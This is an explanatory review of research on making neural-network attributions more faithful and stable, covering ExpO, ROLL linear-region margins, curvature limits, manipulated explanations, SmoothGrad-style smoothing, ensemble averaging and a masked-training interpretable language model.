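For the product x₁·x₂, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each feature, the best linear fit misses only the product of the two noise terms, so its mean squared error is σ⁴. This is 0.0625 for σ = 0.5, which Plumb and colleagues used in training, and 0.0001 for σ = 0.1, which they used in testing.

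The ExpO experiments used networks trained on several regression data sets with 7 to 102 features, and on hospital records to predict deaths. LIME and MAPLE were then used to explain the networks' predictions on new inputs. ExpO reduced the explanations' error by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%. The networks' own prediction error fell on three data sets and was about the same on the others. In a user study, participants used explanations to change a model's prediction, and found this easier with a network trained with ExpO.

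This is good evidence that reducing non-linearity improves local fidelity, at least for small networks on tabular data. But the measure is an absolute squared error, so it falls by 75% if a network's output varies half as much around each input, even if the function is no closer to linear. Dividing the error by the local variation in output would separate this effect from a change in linearity.

Plumb and colleagues also tried a penalty that takes less computation because it varies only one randomly chosen feature at a time. It improved fidelity less on average. One possible reason is that it cannot discourage interactions such as x₁·x₂. This product is exactly linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, so the penalty is zero.

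A workshop version of the paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), reports that the method made explanations on handwritten digits orders of magnitude more stable.

### Enlarging the linear regions

A gradient explanation of a ReLU network is exact until the input reaches the edge of its linear region. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculate the distance from the input to that edge, called the margin, and train networks to increase it.

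Within a region, the value z that enters each hidden unit's ReLU is a linear function of the input. The unit switches on or off where z is zero, which is a distance |z|/‖∇z‖ from the input. The margin is the smallest of these distances:

margin(x) = min over hidden units of |z| / ‖∇z‖

For units in later layers, the linear function holds only while the earlier units keep their on-off pattern. This does not affect the result, because no unit can switch before the nearest one does. In the six-unit network at (1, 1.1), the nearest unit computes −x + y, which has a value of 0.1 and a gradient of length √2, so the margin is 0.07, as in the first section.

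The formula requires the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues compute all of these gradients at once by fixing which units are on and off, which makes the network linear. They then run the network on an input of all zeros and, for each feature, on an input where that feature is 1 and the rest are 0. Subtracting a unit's value on the all-zero input from its value on a feature's input gives the unit's gradient with respect to that feature. In their test, this made a training step about 12 times as fast as with ordinary backpropagation.

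Maximising the margin directly is difficult because it depends on a single unit at a time and on a ratio. Their method, ROLL, instead averages a simpler penalty over many units:

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term discourages units that respond steeply to the input, and the second pushes each unit's value at least 1 away from zero. The table gives the results for a four-layer network on handwritten digits. The last column shows the number of linear regions that contain at least one of the 10,000 test images.

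| Training | Accuracy | Median margin | Largest margin | Regions occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.009 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.009 | 0.11 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.030 | 0.43 | 8,523 |

The median margin grew 15-fold with no loss of accuracy and 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. It was still small, since a step of 0.03 changes one pixel by fewer than eight grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels. The regions extended much further in some directions, since many test images shared a region in the 97% network. Some of these images showed different but similar digits, such as 1 and 7.

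Lee and colleagues found similar gains for a recurrent network that identifies speakers, although they tuned it on the test data. Calculating margins would have taken too long for an 18-layer image classifier on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, so they measured how much the gradient changed when each pixel's value shifted by up to 8/256. ROLL reduced the median change by about 6%, whether they took the average or the largest change around each image, and accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 80.7% without ROLL. The reduction may reflect smaller gradients rather than a more linear network, because ROLL also penalises steep units and the measure is not relative to the size of the gradient.

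### A small region with a lasting explanation

The margin guarantees that the gradient is exact up to the edge of a region, but the gradient may still be nearly right beyond it. Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring regions can even have the same gradient. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps by the unit's own gradient times its effect on the output, and this jump may be tiny in a network with many units.

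When a network has many small bends, the margin, or distance from an input to the nearest edge of its linear piece, is a poor measure of how far an explanation holds. Suppose a ReLU network approximates x² between 0 and 1 with 1,000 straight pieces of equal length. No input is more than 0.0005 from an edge, but the slope changes by only 0.002 at each edge. A step of 0.1 crosses about 100 edges, and the gradient's prediction is off by about 0.01. Doubling the number of pieces would halve the margins and leave this error almost unchanged.

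Margins matter more for proving that a prediction is robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use the same formula for the distance to the region's edge, d_B, and extend it to other measures of distance. They also calculate the distance to the decision boundary, d_D, as if the region's linear function held everywhere. If d_D is smaller than d_B, then d_D is the exact size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Otherwise, no change smaller than d_B can alter it.

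Their training penalty increases both distances, up to chosen targets γ_B and γ_D:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

For misclassified inputs, d_D counts as negative. Croce and colleagues found that increasing d_D alone was not enough to prove good guarantees. This is a reason to want large regions, but it concerns the stability of predictions, not attributions. As Lee and colleagues point out, a function can have stable gradients without having stable outputs. For example, the gradient of 100x is the same everywhere, but a small change in x changes the output a lot.

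### Curvature and manipulated explanations

Anyone who can alter an input slightly may be able to change its explanation without changing the prediction. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, demonstrated this on image classifiers. Starting from an image x and a target attribution t, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

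‖φ(x′) − t‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where φ is the attribution, f gives the model's outputs and γ sets the weight of keeping them constant. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network, so they replaced each ReLU with softplus during the search and tested the result on the original network.

The experiments covered six explanation methods, with 100 images for each. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals and the predicted class never changed, but the attributions came to resemble their targets closely. One target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

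They explain the effect by the shape of the model. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. For f = x₁² + x₂², the surfaces are circles, and moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the gradient by 57 degrees.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this effect for networks that use softplus,

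softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

where a larger β gives a sharper corner. After rescaling each gradient to length 1, the change between two points on the surface is at most the largest curvature of the surface times the distance along it. That curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights.

A manipulated gradient can still accurately describe the model at the altered image. The experiment shows that this description may not hold at the original image, even if the two images look alike.

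### Smoother activations, smaller weights and a Hessian penalty

The follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), changes the network itself. It uses weight decay to keep the weights small, replaces ReLU with softplus, and adds a penalty on the Hessian at each training input.

Calculating the whole Hessian H would take one backward pass per pixel. The training procedure instead draws a random vector v of independent standard normal numbers and calculates Hv, which takes only one extra backward pass. The average of ‖Hv‖² over draws of v equals the sum of the squared entries of H.

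The experiments trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, and compared each image's attribution with the attribution for a noisy copy of that image. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The table gives the average correlation between the two attributions.

| Explainer | Ordinary network | All three techniques |
|---|---|---|
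| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Each technique helped on its own, and moderate settings had little effect on accuracy. Strong weight decay reduced accuracy sharply, and a very small β or a large Hessian penalty also reduced it.

These correlations measure only stability. Before comparing two attributions, Dombrowski and colleagues took absolute values, summed the three colour channels and rescaled the total to 1. If the gradient for two grey pixels changed from (2, 1) to (−2, −1), the two processed attributions would be identical even though the model's response had reversed. An attribution method can also be highly stable because it ignores the model, as guided backpropagation partly does.

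Plumb and colleagues found that ordinary penalties on weight size did not improve their measures of explanation quality. This is consistent with the benefit of weight decay for CIFAR-10, since the data, networks and measures all differ, but that benefit may not extend to local fidelity on other data.

### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues designed a network that limits the slope and curvature of each layer. They rescale the convolutional and fully connected layers so that none can stretch a change in its input, and cap the stretching by the normalisation layers. They also replace the ReLU with a centred softplus,

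ln((1 + e^(βz)) / 2) / β

This function is zero at z = 0, approaches the line z/2 as β shrinks, and approaches the ReLU as β grows. Ordinary softplus goes to infinity as β shrinks, so stacking many layers of it is unstable. Training adjusts a β for each activation layer and a cap for each normalisation layer, and penalises a weighted sum of the βs and the logarithms of the caps. Srinivas and colleagues penalised this sum instead of their upper limit on curvature because that limit multiplies the caps together and so can grow exponentially with depth.

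The networks had 18 layers and were trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The gradient penalty in the table discourages steep slopes. Adversarial training uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. The curvature values are the normalised curvature C(x), averaged over the test images.

| Training | Curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 270.9 | 77.4% | 100 |
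| Softplus and weight decay | 70.4 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature design | 69.5 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.5 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 25.3 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 77.0% | 500 |

Much of a standard network's curvature is unnecessary for its accuracy. Combining a low-curvature design with a gradient penalty reduced curvature more than tenfold, but the design alone is hardly better than softplus with weight decay, which takes no extra time.

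Over a short distance r, the gradient changes by at most about C(x)·r relative to its size. At an input with average curvature, this keeps the change below 10% within a distance of 0.0004 for the standard network and 0.004 for the best one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving a distance of 0.004 is about the same as changing one pixel by one grey level. These distances are for the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, so in other directions it usually takes a longer distance to change by 10%. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise, the best network's gradients were about ten times as stable as the standard network's.

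Average curvature was also similar on training and test images, differing by about 3% for the standard network and 13% to 15% for the low-curvature ones. Most of the reduction in curvature achieved during training should therefore carry over to new inputs of the same kind. The design has not been extended to attention layers, so these results do not cover language models.

### When a stable gradient is also accurate

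For the plain gradient, stability can imply fidelity, because the error of its linear prediction depends only on how much the gradient changes along the step. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length throughout a neighbourhood, the error at distance r is at most 10% of r times the gradient's length.

The experiment by Srinivas and colleagues comes closest to supporting this inference, because it measures how much the gradient changes without discarding its signs or sizes. However, it uses the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the correct label, whereas attributions usually explain a logit or a probability. It also measures the change under random noise, which can miss the directions in which the gradient is least stable.

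The inference does not hold for other attributions. Integrated Gradients can be perfectly stable and still give the wrong direction for a small change, because its scores also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input.

### Smoothing only the explanation

Smoothing can also happen after training, without changing the model. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) calculated the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus (β around 1) in place of each ReLU, and kept the original network for predictions. On manipulated images, this largely restored the original attributions, and the smoothed explanations were also harder to manipulate directly.

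For a network with a single ReLU unit, taking the gradient of a copy that uses softplus instead of ReLU is provably equivalent to SmoothGrad, apart from a small difference in the shape of the noise. In deeper networks, the two methods' attribution maps are only similar. The softplus method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

The smoothed explanation describes a different function. SmoothGrad returns the gradient of

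f̄(x) = E[ f(x + ξ) ]

which is the model's average output when the input contains noise ξ. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0.05, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad returns 0.38. The model's slope is 1, so the attribution underestimates the effect of a step of 0.01 by more than half. It is a better summary of the whole noisy neighbourhood, which includes inputs on both sides of the corner at zero. A developer could remove the mismatch by using f̄ to make the predictions, but each prediction would then take many runs of the model.

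Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, smooth the explanation differently. Their method, RelEx, searches for one mask m that works for many noisy copies xᵢ of an image. The mask has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel and minimises

−average of ln f(m·xᵢ) + λ₁·‖m‖₁ − λ₂·average of ln(1 − f((1 − m)·xᵢ))

where f is the probability of the class being explained and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term keeps the class recognisable from the highlighted pixels, the second keeps the mask small, and the third makes the class unrecognisable from the remaining pixels.

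Lim and colleagues argue that a smaller mask is more robust but less accurate. Their theorems give only a lower limit on robustness and an upper limit on the classification loss, so they do not prove that improving either robustness or accuracy always worsens the other. The method also evaluates pixels by the model's response to partly darkened images, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

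On images altered to mislead the classifier, the masks recovered the original class much more often than earlier methods did. This may help detect an attack. But if the model misclassified an altered image, a mask that supports the original class does not explain that prediction.

### Averaging over independently trained networks

Two networks can have the same design, training data and accuracy but different attributions, because training begins with random weights. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured this variation by training 30 copies of an 18-layer classifier on ten classes of photographs. All were 87% to 89% accurate. For each image, the researchers divided the size of the mean attribution by the size of the standard deviation across the networks.

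For gradients, this signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the differences between networks were larger than what they had in common. The ratio was 0.39 for SHAP, about 0.7 for Integrated Gradients and 1.0 for LIME. Grad-CAM applied to the top layer had the highest ratio, 2.4, but its maps are much coarser.

Averaging the attributions of n networks multiplies the ratio by √n. With 30 networks, the factor is about 5.5, which raises the ratio for gradients from 0.59 to about 3.2.

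Woerl and colleagues also varied the networks' non-linearity. On a simpler data set of clothing images, they trained 20 networks for each combination of width and depth, with and without ReLU units and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Adding either ReLU or max-pooling sharply reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Greater depth also reduced it, while greater width increased it. Replacing ReLU with softplus made little difference, so the ReLU's sharp corner does not appear to be the main cause.

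This is evidence that non-linearity makes attributions vary between training runs, but it does not show that any of them are inaccurate. The networks may have learned different functions, in which case a faithful explainer should return different scores. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and one network returns x₁ while another returns x₂. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are both correct, but the average, (½, ½), is not the gradient of either network.

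The average gradient is exactly the gradient of the networks' average output, so it describes the ensemble and suits a hospital that uses the ensemble to make predictions. It may also suit Woerl and colleagues' purpose, which is to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample are related to a patient's outcome. But it is the wrong explanation for someone affected by a single network's decision.

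### Language models trained on masked text

Deletion tests on language models often use inputs the model never saw in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address this by training on such inputs instead of making the network smoother. They define an attribution as faithful with respect to a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

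- Agreement: for every intervention in the set, the change in the logit that the scores predict is within ξ of the actual change.
- Validity: the model's training included the kinds of altered input that the interventions produce.

This definition makes explicit the neighbourhood and the acceptable error, which claims of local faithfulness often leave unspecified. It also explains why gradients can fail, since ordinary training does not require a model to be linear over a change as large as removing a word.

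Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and learns by filling in gaps. Training replaces random tokens with a mask symbol, at rates that range from none of the text to all of it, and the model predicts the missing tokens. To score a token, one masks it and measures the fall in the logit of the output:

αᵢ = logit for the full text − logit with token i masked

Text with a masked token is ordinary input for this model, so the score is less likely to be an effect of unusual input.

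Masked training does not make the effects of tokens additive. In the earlier example of "never fails", the output was 2 with both words, −2 with either one alone and 1 with neither. Removing either word alone lowers the output by 4, so each word has a score of 4. Adding the scores predicts that removing both would lower the output by 8, but it falls by only 1. The attribution is faithful with zero tolerance if the set contains only single removals, but it needs a tolerance of at least 7 if the set also includes removing both words.

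Steerling-8B also has a layer of concepts, which are directions in its internal state that the developers label with topics or styles. The output logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder:

logit = Σ contribution of each concept + remainder

Editing a concept in this layer changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount, because the step from the concepts to the logit is linear.

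Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without this layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made training slightly less efficient, but the drop in efficiency did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through the concept layer and less through the remainder.

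These results at different scales concern concepts, so they do not show whether attributions to input tokens also become more accurate. The exact sum covers only the last step of the calculation, and a deep non-linear network still computes the concepts from the input tokens.
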